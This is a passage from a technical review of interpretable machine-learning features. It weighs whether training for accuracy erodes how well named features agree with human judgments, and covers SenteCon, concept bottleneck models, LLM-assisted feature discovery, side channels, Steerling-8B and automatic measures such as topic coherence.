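For example, let *m* = (0.8, 0) and *u* = (0, 0.6), with *s* = 1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. Let the average sentiment of the words be 0.5 for food, 0 for money and −0.5 for death. The centroids before scaling are (0.8, 0.3), (0.8, 0) and (0.8, −0.3). The ratings in the table are invented and use the usual scale from 0 to 2.

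| Text | Human ratings (food, money, death) | Model's scores (food, money, death) | Correlation across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pizza was delicious." | 2, 0, 0 | 0.96, 0.80, 0.54 | 0.79 |
| "The pizza was cold and greasy." | 2, 0, 0 | 0.54, 0.80, 0.96 | −0.93 |
| "The funeral was a beautiful farewell." | 0, 0, 2 | 0.96, 0.80, 0.54 | −0.93 |
| "He died alone and in pain." | 0, 0, 2 | 0.54, 0.80, 0.96 | 0.79 |

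The text about bad pizza scores highest on death, and the text about a beautiful funeral scores highest on food. The mean correlation across topics is −0.07, and the correlation across texts is exactly 0 for both food and death. Yet the food score minus the death score is 0.42 for every positive text and −0.42 for every negative one, so a linear layer classifies all four texts correctly. The scores for two of the texts agree well with the ratings, but only because people happen to write more pleasantly about pizza than about death.

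### Evidence that networks discard other variation

Image classifiers can come close to this ideal. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described an effect they called neural collapse. When researchers keep training a classifier that already gets every training image right, the last-layer embeddings of each class shrink toward the class average. These averages spread out as evenly as possible, which takes one dimension fewer than the number of classes. With two labels, the embeddings end up near two points on a line, as in the example. With the three sentiment labels of MELD (positive, negative and neutral), they would need a plane, and every topic score would combine two numbers instead of using one.

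SenteCon's encoder probably did not collapse fully. Lin and Morency trained it for 15 epochs, or passes through the data, but kept the version with the best cross-validation loss, which usually comes before a network fits its training data perfectly. The collapse also concerns training data, and embeddings of new texts can vary more. But a partial collapse would be enough to lower agreement.

Some of SenteCon's accuracy results are consistent with a partial collapse. Before fine-tuning, the 52 topic scores predicted MELD sentiment less well than the full embedding, and afterwards they did equally well. If most of the remaining variation lies along a few directions related to the label, almost any set of 52 cosine scores will capture it. After fine-tuning, replacing LIWC with Empath changes the accuracy of SenteCon+ by at most 0.4 percentage points on the three sentiment classification tasks.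 Similarly, Tapli and colleagues found that the accuracy of image classifiers with only linear layers hardly depended on whether the concepts were relevant or random strings. But this evidence is weak, because the two lexicons were already within about 2 points of each other before fine-tuning, and a linear layer can recover the label from many scores without any collapse.

Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that fine-tuning can distort good pre-trained features. On ten image datasets, fine-tuning the whole network gave on average 2 percent higher accuracy on familiar kinds of images than training only a new final layer, but 7 percent lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. They argue that fine-tuning changes the features in directions that occur in the training data and leaves other directions nearly unchanged, so that the two no longer fit together. They measured accuracy, not agreement with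 people, but the result shows that useful properties of a pre-trained encoder can deteriorate while accuracy on the training task improves.

The closest evidence on named concepts comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models*, which trained ordinary networks on the task labels alone and then tried to read the concepts out of them with linear predictors. On knee X-rays, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for models trained to predict the concepts. On birds, the linear predictors got 9.3 percent of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.4 percent for the concept-trained models. Information about the concepts was therefore less accessible in networks trained only for the task. But the comparison doesn't include the same networks before task training, so it can't show how much of that information training removed.

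### Could the fall be an artefact?

Alternatively, the fine-tuned encoder may still represent what people rate, but SenteCon's scoring method or Lin and Morency's measure of agreement may no longer capture it. Cosine similarity depends on how much the embeddings vary in each direction. Every score stays the same if fine-tuning rotates all the embeddings, including the centroids, but stretching them in one direction can change the scores completely without losing any information.

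Suppose the first coordinate of an embedding is the subject (1 for food, −1 for death) and the second is the sentiment. The food centroid is at (1, 0.2) and the complaint about cold pizza is at (1, −1), so their cosine is 0.8/1.44, or 0.55. If fine-tuning multiplies the second coordinate by 5, the centroid moves to (1, 1), the complaint moves to (1, −5), and their cosine becomes −4/7.21, or −0.55. For the four texts above, placed at (±1, ±1) before the stretch, the correlation between food scores and human ratings falls from 0.98 to 0.20. The first coordinate hasn't changed and still separates the pizza texts from the others perfectly, so a new food direction, (1, 0), would give full agreement.

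In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a cosine can miss structure in the embeddings, which is another reason to be careful with cosines. They compared the directions of known concepts with those of unnamed features in a network, looking for hidden variables that upset the expected relation between two concepts. In simulations, a measure that weights each direction by its effect on the predicted label detected such a variable (*p* = 0.005), while the ordinary cosine did not (*p* = 0.12). The study involved no human ratings, however, and weighting directions by the label would probably make a topic score follow the label even more closely.

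The centroids are a second possible source of error. Plain SenteCon computes them from single words, but the encoder was fine-tuned on lines of dialogue, so words and sentences may have moved in different ways. If this were the main problem, correlations should have fallen less for SenteCon+, because its centroids come from whole MELD lines. But on the ten lines with published correlations, its mean correlation fell by 0.25, compared with 0.17 for plain SenteCon. A mismatch between words and sentences is therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall.

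The third possibility is that fine-tuning only shifted the topics' average scores. This could lower the correlation across topics, the only one Lin and Morency reported, without affecting the correlation across texts.

None of these possibilities explains what Saralajew and colleagues found with models that score each bird attribute from a single small patch of the photograph. These models learned the attributes from annotations and had no word lists or centroids. Training them on the species labels as well as the attributes lowered their concept accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although joint training on whole photographs slightly improved concept accuracy in the experiments described above. An artefact could still explain part of what happened to SenteCon. Even then, fine-tuned SenteCon would give users misnamed features, because they see the cosine scores and not the better scores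 that someone could have computed.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about measurements that nobody appears to have published for SenteCon.

| What fine-tuning did | Correlation across texts | Agreement among texts with the same label | Agreement after refitting the topic directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed variation unrelated to the label | Falls | Close to zero | Stays low |
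| Stretched the directions related to the label | Falls | Mostly survives | Recovers |
| Shifted the topics' average scores | Unchanged | Unchanged | Little to recover |

The first two measurements need only the public ratings and the two encoders. Subtracting each topic's mean before correlating across topics would also show whether the averages shifted. If they did, most of the fall in agreement should disappear. The second column requires splitting the 100 rated lines by sentiment, which leaves few lines in each group, so the answer would be clear only for common topics.

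Refitting means keeping the fine-tuned encoder as it is and learning a new direction for each topic from human ratings, then testing it on other lines. Doing the same with the pre-trained encoder would provide the comparison missing from the X-ray and bird experiments. A hundred lines are too few to fit directions in 768 dimensions reliably. An easier substitute, which needs no new ratings, is to test whether the fine-tuned embeddings can linearly predict the pre-trained topic scores on MELD's 2,610 test lines. If they can, the embeddings still contain the topic information, at least as far as the pre-trained scores captured it.

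A researcher could also save the encoder after every epoch and plot agreement against accuracy. If agreement kept falling after accuracy had leveled off, stopping earlier would preserve some agreement without lowering accuracy. Repeating the fine-tuning with labels for a line's topic instead of its sentiment would test the role of the task. If training discards information that doesn't help predict the label, agreement should fall for topics such as anger but not for topics such as food and death.

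## The view that the loss of agreement can be avoided

Researchers who think the loss of agreement is avoidable attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning, not to training for accuracy in general. A developer could instead use the task labels only to decide which features a model needs, without letting them change the features' values.

### A criterion for each feature

Wang and colleagues have worked out this approach in detail. For them, a named feature consists of a written definition and a rule that answers yes or no for each text. The feature *f* is interpretable if

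κ(*f*) ≥ κ* and |ρ(*f*, *y*)| ≤ τ.

Here κ(*f*) is Cohen's kappa between two annotators who work independently and know only the written definition, and ρ(*f*, *y*) is the correlation between the feature's answers and the label *y* on texts kept out of training. Wang and colleagues set κ* to 0.70. They also require each feature to improve predictions on new texts when added to the others.

The second condition limits how well a single feature can predict the label. If both labels are equally common, a yes/no feature whose correlation with the label is ρ can classify at most a share (1 + |ρ|)/2 of the texts correctly on its own. A limit of τ = 0.60 on |ρ| therefore caps this accuracy at 80 percent. A rival method produced the concept "mention of athlete or sports team" for recognizing sports news, which is nearly a copy of the label. Its correlation with the label was 0.94, and it reached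 97 percent accuracy alone.

In their experiments, Wang and colleagues set τ to 1, which switches this condition off, because they wanted to see whether their method would produce distinct features anyway. The highest correlation for any feature was 0.59, so every feature would have passed a limit of 0.60. The experiments therefore don't show how much a stricter limit would reduce accuracy.

### Proposing, examining and selecting

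LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD) uses three language models from different companies. The first, a version of Grok 4, proposes features. It starts by looking for differences between two random groups of texts with opposite labels. Once this stops helping, it compares pairs of similar texts with opposite labels. Because these texts share much of their content, the model has to find specific differences and is less likely to restate the label in broad terms.

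Some proposals are patterns that a computer can search for, such as a final game score. Others are instructions for reading a text, such as to check whether it invokes a statute without giving a personal narrative. GPT-4o mini applies each definition to the texts, and a DeepSeek model then does the same without seeing GPT-4o mini's answers. LFD discards any feature on which the two models have a kappa below 0.70.

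LFD adds a surviving feature to the list only if it explains part of the label that the earlier features do not. A second version of a listed feature adds almost nothing, so LFD rejects it. The search ends when no candidate improves accuracy enough, and a final step removes features that the classifier does not need.

Fine-tuning SenteCon changes the topics' scores but not the topics themselves. In LFD, training changes which features are on the list, but not their definitions or how they are applied. Training on the labels can therefore add or remove the feature "contains a final game score", but can't change what it detects.

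### The noise bound

Wang and colleagues justify the threshold of 0.70 with a bound on annotation errors. Suppose that each text has a correct answer under the definition, and that two annotators each get it wrong with probability η, independently of each other. If the feature applies to half the texts, they agree with probability 1 − 2η(1 − η), and chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then

κ = (1 − 2η)².

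For a rarer or more common feature, the same error rate gives a lower kappa. In every case, therefore,

η ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2.

A kappa of at least 0.70 limits the error rate, η, to about 0.08. According to earlier work on learning from wrong labels, such errors can inflate the bound on a classifier's extra error on new texts by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). For a kappa of 0.70, this factor is 1/√0.70, or about 1.20.

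The bound is weakest where annotators make the same mistakes, because they can then agree without being right. On science and technology news, the two language models agreed far more than people did on features that require reading, so Wang and colleagues put the realistic factor there at 1.30 to 1.45. They also call the result stylized because it treats features one at a time and does not fully account for how the features' errors combine.

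Even with independent errors, the bound only concerns how well annotators apply the definition. If a feature named "anger" were defined as "contains an exclamation mark", annotators would agree perfectly and η would be 0, even though the name would be wrong.

### Accuracy on ten tasks

The closest competitor is the Text Bottleneck Model, which uses a single language model to propose and apply the concepts. The table compares the two with methods that use an embedding of 3,072 unnamed numbers. The "sparse probe" is a linear classifier that ignores many of these numbers, and the last column shows a more flexible classifier that uses all of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two labels, so guessing gives 0.5.

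| Task | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model | Sparse probe | Full embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising texts | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.585 | 0.630 |
| Loan applications | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.790 |
| Consumer complaints | 0.565 | 0.550 | 0.630 | 0.600 |
| Gaslighting | 0.605 | 0.530 | 0.620 | 0.630 |
| Deceptive reviews | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.870 | 0.860 |
| Sarcasm | 0.575 | 0.705 | 0.750 | 0.680 |
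| News: science and technology | 0.855 | 0.835 | 0.915 | 0.895 |
| News: sports | 0.885 | 0.980 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| News: world | 0.810 | 0.830 | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| News: business | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.895 | 0.855 |
| Mean | 0.708 | 0.707 | 0.790 | 0.782 |

LFD and the Text Bottleneck Model are tied. Every score is a multiple of 0.005, which suggests that each task had 200 test texts. With that many, a score near 0.7 has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. On all four news tasks, the Text Bottleneck Model also used at least one concept whose correlation with the label exceeded 0.60.

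Unnamed features still score clearly higher. LFD trails the full embedding by 7 points on average, though it is ahead on advertising texts and 26 points behind on deceptive reviews. Wang and colleagues explain that the signal in deceptive reviews lies more in context and tone than in anything a short rule can capture. A third method, which reduces the embedding to as many numbers as LFD has features, has a stated mean of 0.763, but its ten scores average 0.753.

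The loss of accuracy therefore disappears only in comparison with another named-feature method. The results don't settle the SenteCon question either, because Lin and Morency gained accuracy by fine-tuning an encoder, and Wang and colleagues list a fine-tuned BERT among their comparison methods but give no score for it in their ten-task results.

### How well people agree on the features

To test whether people could apply the definitions, Wang and colleagues recruited 194 raters for two of the tasks. At least three people applied each feature to the same 25 texts. The table gives the average kappa between raters, and between the language model's answers and the raters' majority answers.

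| Task | Comparison | LFD | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | People with people | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | Model with people | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | People with people | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | Model with people | 0.84 | 0.43 |

On science and technology news, LFD's features agree much better with human ratings and are slightly more accurate. This is the best evidence here that a model need not trade agreement against accuracy. On sarcasm, the conflict remains because the Text Bottleneck Model is 13 points more accurate with features that people can hardly apply consistently. Another 38 raters judged how much each feature revealed the label. They rated LFD's features as more distinct from the label on all ten tasks, and gave the lowest possible rating to four of the Text Bottleneck Model's six sarcasm concepts, including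 "mock sincerity".

Much of LFD's advantage comes from features that are easy to apply. Two computers searching for the same pattern always agree, so pattern-matching features pass the kappa test by construction. People also easily recognize a pattern such as a game score. For five science and technology news features that require reading, the average kappa between people was only 0.39, no better than the 0.45 for the Text Bottleneck Model's nine concepts on the same task.

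LIWC's word counts are just as reproducible, but the matched words often don't express the emotion in the category's name. LFD avoids this by giving each pattern a name that describes it. This makes the explanations accurate, but it doesn't help a psychologist who needs a score for anger. LFD is also slow, taking 3 to 10 hours for a set of 1,000 texts, and costs $5 to $15.

### Training the concepts first

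Someone who needs particular concepts can use sequential training, which fits the concept predictor to human annotations before introducing the task. Task errors then don't change the concept predictor, so they can't make its features diverge from the concepts they are named for. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) recommends this as a compromise, since joint training often gives the best accuracy but lets concepts drift. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) also expects some loss of task performance.

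The loss can be very small. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) orders the concepts by usefulness so that one model can predict from the first 8, the first 16 or all 112. With all 112 concepts, the sequential version identified 73.75 percent of bird species correctly and the joint version 73.20 percent. With only the first 16, the sequential version identified 72.09 percent and the joint version 63.24 percent.

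Birds are an easy case for this method, however, because all birds of a species get the same attribute labels, so a model that learns to predict the attributes already learns a great deal about species. The equally good results on knee X-rays are better evidence, though even a separately trained concept predictor can leak information.

SenteCon with a pre-trained encoder resembles sequential training, since the task labels don't change its features. It is considerably less accurate than the fine-tuned version, but its encoder wasn't trained on human ratings of the topics. A full sequential version would first train the encoder to predict those ratings, then fit the linear layer to the task. This might recover some of the lost accuracy, but it would need ratings of far more than 100 lines.

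### Adding human agreement to the loss

Joint training can also keep features close to the concepts they are named after if the concept term in its loss has enough weight. For SenteCon, that term would measure the distance between the topic scores and the human ratings. It could instead penalize movement away from the pre-trained scores, which would require no new ratings but could at most preserve the moderate agreement those scores already have.

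Even with an agreement term, a feature can still carry extra information about the label. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) therefore trains five label predictors on the same concept scores, each with a random fifth of the scores removed, and then adds a sensitivity penalty. Presumably the extra information is less useful when it has to work for five different predictors.

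Accurate concepts may also leak less information about the task. In the jointly trained models of *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), well-detected concepts leaked significantly less than poorly detected ones. This compares different concepts, so it doesn't prove that improving the detection of a given concept would reduce its leakage. Concepts that are easy to see might leave less room for other information.

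### Asking people about the definitions

People can also prevent drift directly by rejecting changes that would make a feature more predictive but less true to its name. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) presents such a method for medical records and other count data. The user starts each concept with one item, such as a diagnosis of generalized anxiety for "anxiety". To propose each further item, the program finds those that would most improve the prediction and picks the one the user is most likely to accept. A user would reject "other insomnia" as a sign of anxiety even if it helped to predict a patient's treatment.

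A concept is present if the record contains any of its accepted items, so anyone can read its definition. Lage and Doshi-Velez tested the method on restaurant reviews, to predict whether the average rating was good or bad, and on psychiatric records, to predict prescriptions. They measured concept accuracy by how closely the concepts matched definitions they had written by hand.

| Method | Reviews: task (%) | Reviews: concepts (%) | Records: task (%) | Records: concepts (%) |
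|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on definitions | 78.0 | 70.7 | 60.6 | 77.8 |
| Feedback on single cases | 75.3 | 61.2 | 58.1 | 59.8 |
| Topic model with feedback | 81.1 | 59.6 | 61.1 | 64.8 |
| Neural network | 90.9 | – | 63.5 | – |
| Random forest | 93.5 | – | 67.0 | – |

Feedback on definitions gives the most accurate concepts on both datasets. Its task accuracy is only slightly lower than that of the best concept-based method on the records, and 3 points lower on the reviews. The two methods without concepts still have higher task accuracy, by 13 to 16 points on the reviews. The users were also simulated by a program that accepted every item in the handwritten definition, which real people would not do so consistently.

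### Side channels

All these methods are limited when the named features don't contain enough information to predict the label. One remedy is a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that the label predictor receives alongside the named features. The model can then encode the missing information in the side channel instead of in the named features.

The danger is that the model will use the side channel for everything. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure this by replacing the side channel with values that don't depend on the input. Their score is the share of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor was flexible enough to use them.

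Debot and Marra then penalized the difference between predictions with and without the side channel. On portraits of celebrities, a linear model that predicted whether a person is young reached 84.75 percent accuracy with the penalty and 84.94 percent without it. With the penalty, the largest weights belonged to concepts such as gray hair instead of unnamed numbers.

The penalty reduces accuracy much more when a linear layer can't compute the label from the concepts. Suppose the label is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two separates the cases, so the model needs the side channel even though the concepts fully determine the label. On a task of adding two handwritten digits, linear models were either accurate or independent of the side channel, but not both.

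Debot and Marra's score doesn't measure agreement with people. They treat the concepts as interpretable on the assumption that developers have dealt with leakage separately. If they haven't, a model penalized for using its side channel could move the same information into its named features, which would improve the score while making the names less accurate.

### A defense of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga's *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model limited to them will be inaccurate. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information covers what the concepts miss about the label, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a person corrects that concept.

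Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a loss term that penalizes label errors made when the true concept values replace the predicted ones. The main test used only 22 attributes of the bird photographs. One model had these 22 features and 500 unnamed ones. The comparison model had only the 22, with a label predictor trained on their true values.

| Measure | With 500 unnamed features | Named features only |
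|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy (%) | 73.31 | 47.61 |
| Concept AUC (%) | 93.65 | 93.90 |

The larger model gains almost 26 points, while its named features match the annotations nearly as well. It also uses the concepts much as the smaller model does. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted features, about as many as two copies of the smaller model shared (4.5). Without the extra loss term, the overlap was only 2.0.

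This is strong evidence that agreement can survive a large gain in accuracy, at least when measured against the kind of annotations used for birds. But the extra information in this model is mostly in separate unnamed features, so the experiment supports side channels more than leakage into named features. Leaky models without the added loss sometimes hardly responded to corrections. Verghese and colleagues also proved that the two conditions do not rule out harmful corrections.

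Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such a model only partly explains its predictions, and replies that experts only partly explain theirs. A model without leakage would offer the same 22 concepts and be wrong far more often, which is a good reason to prefer the larger model for identifying birds. For a doctor who has to justify a decision, it matters more whether this particular prediction came from the concepts on the screen, and average accuracy doesn't show that.

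### Fine-tuning on categories close to the names

Whether fine-tuning harms agreement also depends on the labels. In *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?*, Zhu, Duan and Li (2026) fine-tuned two encoders to recognize which of 28 Reddit communities a post came from. Seventeen of the communities concern mental health topics, such as depression or anxiety. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each community's posts and compared the distances between these averages with an expert table of each community's symptoms, in which two communities are close if they share many symptoms.

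| Encoder | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.541 | 0.712 |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.628 | 0.763 |

The figures are rank correlations across pairs of mental-health communities. Fine-tuning raised both, although the encoders never saw the symptom table.

This is probably because the labels and the table divide up the same subject. An encoder needs to keep information about symptoms to separate posts about depression from posts about anxiety, but it can treat them alike if it only has to separate positive, negative and neutral lines. With 28 labels, the averages can also spread out in up to 27 dimensions, compared with two for three labels. More labels are not enough by themselves, however, because if the embeddings collapsed completely, all the averages would be equally far apart and the similarity between anxiety and depression would be lost.

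The same reasoning suggests that fine-tuning SenteCon to recognize the topic of a line would preserve or raise its agreement on those topics. But the Reddit result doesn't test this directly, because it concerns distances between averages over many posts, and nobody rated single posts on named features. Training on human judgments can also reduce accuracy on other tasks, as it did for the image model DINOv2.

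### Named concepts inside a language model

In the largest attempt to avoid the conflict, the company Guide Labs built named concepts into Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, first had a language model tag millions of passages. They grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, had a language model name them, and trained a smaller model to mark the concepts throughout the training text.

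Before Steerling-8B predicts a word, it splits its internal state *h* into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

The first part, *k*, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, *u*, is a weighted sum of vectors for about 100,000 unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The score of each possible word is linear in *h*, so it is exactly the sum of the contributions from *k*, *u* and ε. The model is trained both to predict the text and to detect the marked concepts.

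Since ε makes up any difference, the split alone doesn't force the model to use its named concepts. Randomly dropping ε during training encourages the model to use them. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε entirely in a smaller model, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability. They report that concepts account for 87.6 percent of the size of the contributions to a word's score, but this figure includes unnamed concepts.

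Steerling-8B's average benchmark score is within about 10 percent of that of similar-sized open models. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer only slightly changed how fast models improved with computing power, and models from larger training runs detected concepts better. During Steerling-8B's long training run, however, errors in detecting concepts fell early and then rose slowly.

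The conflict would plausibly be milder here than in SenteCon, because predicting text of every kind requires information about anger, money, death and most other things people have names for, whereas predicting sentiment doesn't. But the concept detection measure compares the model with labels from another model, so it doesn't establish agreement with people.

The human study tested the names. In its first phase, nine people saw lists of words that are unusually common in passages marked with a concept, for 100 concepts in all. They suggested a name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a recognizable concept. They rated 55 percent of the lists 4 or 5 out of 5 and found 17 percent incoherent.

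In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from. They found the machine-written names at least as suitable as those written by people, with averages of 3.98 and 3.50 out of 5. The names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72. But the words in each list came from many passages, and a name that fits the list can still be wrong for a particular text. In a separate check, three people rated how well the assigned concepts fitted 50 passages, but those concepts came from the tagging stage, not from Steerling-8B's own scores.

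## Can automatic scores or language models stand in for human raters?

People could hardly rate Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts across its training text, so Madsen and colleagues compared its concept scores with another model's labels. Many researchers turn to such substitutes because human ratings are expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, note that an earlier study spent at least $12,000 on human judgments of 767 units (neurons and similar parts) in nine image models. Doing the same for every unit of 835 models would cost over $1 billion. A substitute makes comparisons on this scale possible, but researchers still need human ratings to check whether its answers match people's.

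### Topic coherence

Topic model researchers adopted a substitute after Chang and colleagues found that a better held-out likelihood doesn't guarantee more meaningful topics. Topic coherence measures how strongly a learned topic's most probable words tend to occur near each other in a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia. The usual version is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI). For two words *a* and *b*,

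NPMI = log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))] / −log *P*(*a*, *b*),

where *P*(*a*) is the share of short stretches of text, often ten words long, that contain *a*, and *P*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both words. NPMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if neither occurs without the other.

Suppose "film" and "movie" each occur in 200 of 10,000 stretches of text, and together in 100. They would appear together in only about 4 by chance, so their NPMI is log 25 / log 100, or 0.70. If "tax" also occurs in 200 stretches, 4 of them with "film" and 4 with "movie", its NPMI with each is 0. A topic with these three top words then has an average NPMI of 0.23.

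In 2014 Lau and colleagues found that NPMI correlated with human ratings of topics and with word intrusion scores, especially when scores were averaged over all of a model's topics. Developers then largely stopped collecting human ratings. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021), Hoyle, Goel and colleagues examined 40 papers on topic models that use neural networks. All 40 claimed more coherent topics than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation.

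The evidence for NPMI came from older models, so Hoyle and colleagues compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles. At least 15 people judged each topic, either by rating how related its words were on a three-point scale or by trying to spot an intruder word. NPMI was clearly highest for D-VAE, whose Wikipedia topics averaged 0.256 against 0.156 for LDA. The human results had no clear winner, since D-VAE did better on word intrusion and LDA did better on ratings.

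For single topics, the rank correlation between NPMI and the human scores was only 0.36 to 0.48, even with Wikipedia, the best reference collection. To estimate how often NPMI would mislead a developer, the researchers repeatedly drew two random sets of 50 topics and treated them as the output of two models. They found that 31 to 45 percent of the significant differences in NPMI between such sets had no counterpart in the human scores.

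The table shows some of the topics on which NPMI and people differed most.

| Some of the topic's words | NPMI | Average rating (1 to 3) | People who found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, earns, otc, qtr, nyse | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| waterline, turrets, boilers, amidships | 0.33 | 1.93 | 65% |
| bedroom, bath, taxes, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| medicaid, medicare, hospitals, patients | 0.13 | 2.80 | 96% |
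| city, mayor, county, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

The first two topics consist of specialist words that regularly appear together, which is typical of D-VAE. Respondents knew the words in its topics about 70 percent of the time, compared with over 90 percent for the other two models. Excluding respondents who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but NPMI still exaggerated the differences between models. The human tasks have faults too. The "bedroom" topic is reasonable for this collection because it matches the newspaper's property listings, but only 23 percent of respondents found its intruder.

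### Coherence in a specialized field

Raters who know the subject should have less trouble with unfamiliar words. For *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues recruited ten philosophy students to judge topics from 16,917 articles on the philosophy of science. They compared six kinds of topic model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics. Their coherence measure, *C*ᵥ, also builds on NPMI, but compares each top word's pattern of NPMI values with the pattern for the whole topic.

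Top2Vec had the highest coherence at every size (0.72 to 0.80) but the lowest accuracy on word intrusion, 69 percent. BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the highest accuracy, 90 percent. Both models' intruders were less similar to the topic's own words, which probably made them easier to spot, but correcting for this did not change the ranking. The confidence intervals are wide, so the exact order of the six models is uncertain. Still, a developer choosing by coherence would have picked Top2Vec, whose topics these readers found hardest to recognize.

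A model's topics can also be coherent but nearly identical. Prouteau and colleagues devised a word-mixing task to test for this. A person sees eight words, either the top eight of one topic or the top four of each of two similar topics, and decides whether they come from one topic or two. Four of the words are in bold, and in a mixed set these all come from the same topic, so the person only has to judge whether the two groups differ.

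Top2Vec did best on this task, with an F1 of 0.80. It also had the highest diversity, an automatic measure that divides the number of different words in the topics' top-word lists by the total number of places on those lists. But diversity did not always match human performance, since CFMF-emb had lower diversity than its close relative CFMF, yet people found its topics easier to tell apart. The raters agreed much less on word mixing (kappa 0.27) than on word intrusion (kappa 0.69), so small differences in the word-mixing scores mean little.

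### Scores for image features

For image models, Zimmermann and colleagues automated the kind of experiment that Colin and colleagues later replaced with a clicking task, in which people see images with high and low values of a unit and choose which of two new images activates it more. The machine interpretability score replaces the person with a program that measures how similar two images look. Let *E*⁺ and *E*⁻ be the two sets of examples, let *s*(*q*, *E*) be the average similarity of a new image *q* to a set, and let *D*(*q*) = *s*(*q*, *E*⁺) − *s*(*q*, *E*⁻). The estimated probability of a correct choice is

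*p* = σ(α × [*D*(*q*⁺) − *D*(*q*⁻)]),

where *q*⁺ is the new image with the higher activation, *q*⁻ is the other, σ converts any number into a probability, and α is a constant fitted to a small part of the human data. The unit's score is the average of *p* over 20 such choices.

The score correlated with the human results at 0.98 across model averages and at 0.80 across single units. Only about 30 people had judged each unit, so chance variation in their answers would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then scored units that nobody had tested and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring in each of two networks. As predicted, 236 new participants did better on the high-scoring units than other participants had done on random units, and worse on the low-scoring ones. This is stronger evidence than the correlations because the predictions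 came before the ratings.

But when a program replaces human raters, the flaws in their task remain. A program that compares each new image with both sets of examples can answer by elimination, as Colin and colleagues found people often do.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a simpler measure, which they call clarity. They take the images that most strongly activate a unit, embed them with a model such as CLIP, and average the cosine similarities between all pairs. Two related measures estimate how similar two units are and whether one unit responds to several unrelated things. In studies with more than 218 participants, all three measures had correlations above 0.74 with human judgments.

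The two projects reach different conclusions about accuracy. Across the 835 image classifiers, the machine interpretability score fell as accuracy rose, with a correlation of about −0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one network through training and found that the score peaked after the first pass through the data, then slowly declined while accuracy improved. Dreyer and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet50 and found clearer units in the one that was more extensively trained and more accurate. They examined only units near the output of a few networks, so the results need not conflict. Neither result directly tests agreement with human ratings, because neither score uses feature names, which means it can't show whether a feature called "black wing" tracks black wings.

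### From an average to a single feature

An automatic score can be accurate enough for comparing models but too unreliable for judging a single feature. Suppose its errors on single features are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.10. The average over 100 features then has an error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.05 between two models. But for a single feature, the score is off by more than 0.10 about a third of the time.

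*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares how people and language models rated the behavior of 25 other language models. On single samples of behavior, the correlation between the two sets of ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. Agreement improved substantially when the researchers averaged the ratings for each of the 25 models.

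Averaging a score over a model's features does not remove errors that the features share. If NPMI overrates specialist vocabulary and many of D-VAE's topics consist of it, D-VAE's average will be too high however many topics are averaged. A high correlation between model averages therefore supports using a score to rank models like those in the test. Deciding which features to keep or discard requires a high correlation across individual features. On that measure, the machine interpretability score comes close to the highest correlation that the human data allow, while NPMI falls far short.

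### When developers optimize the score

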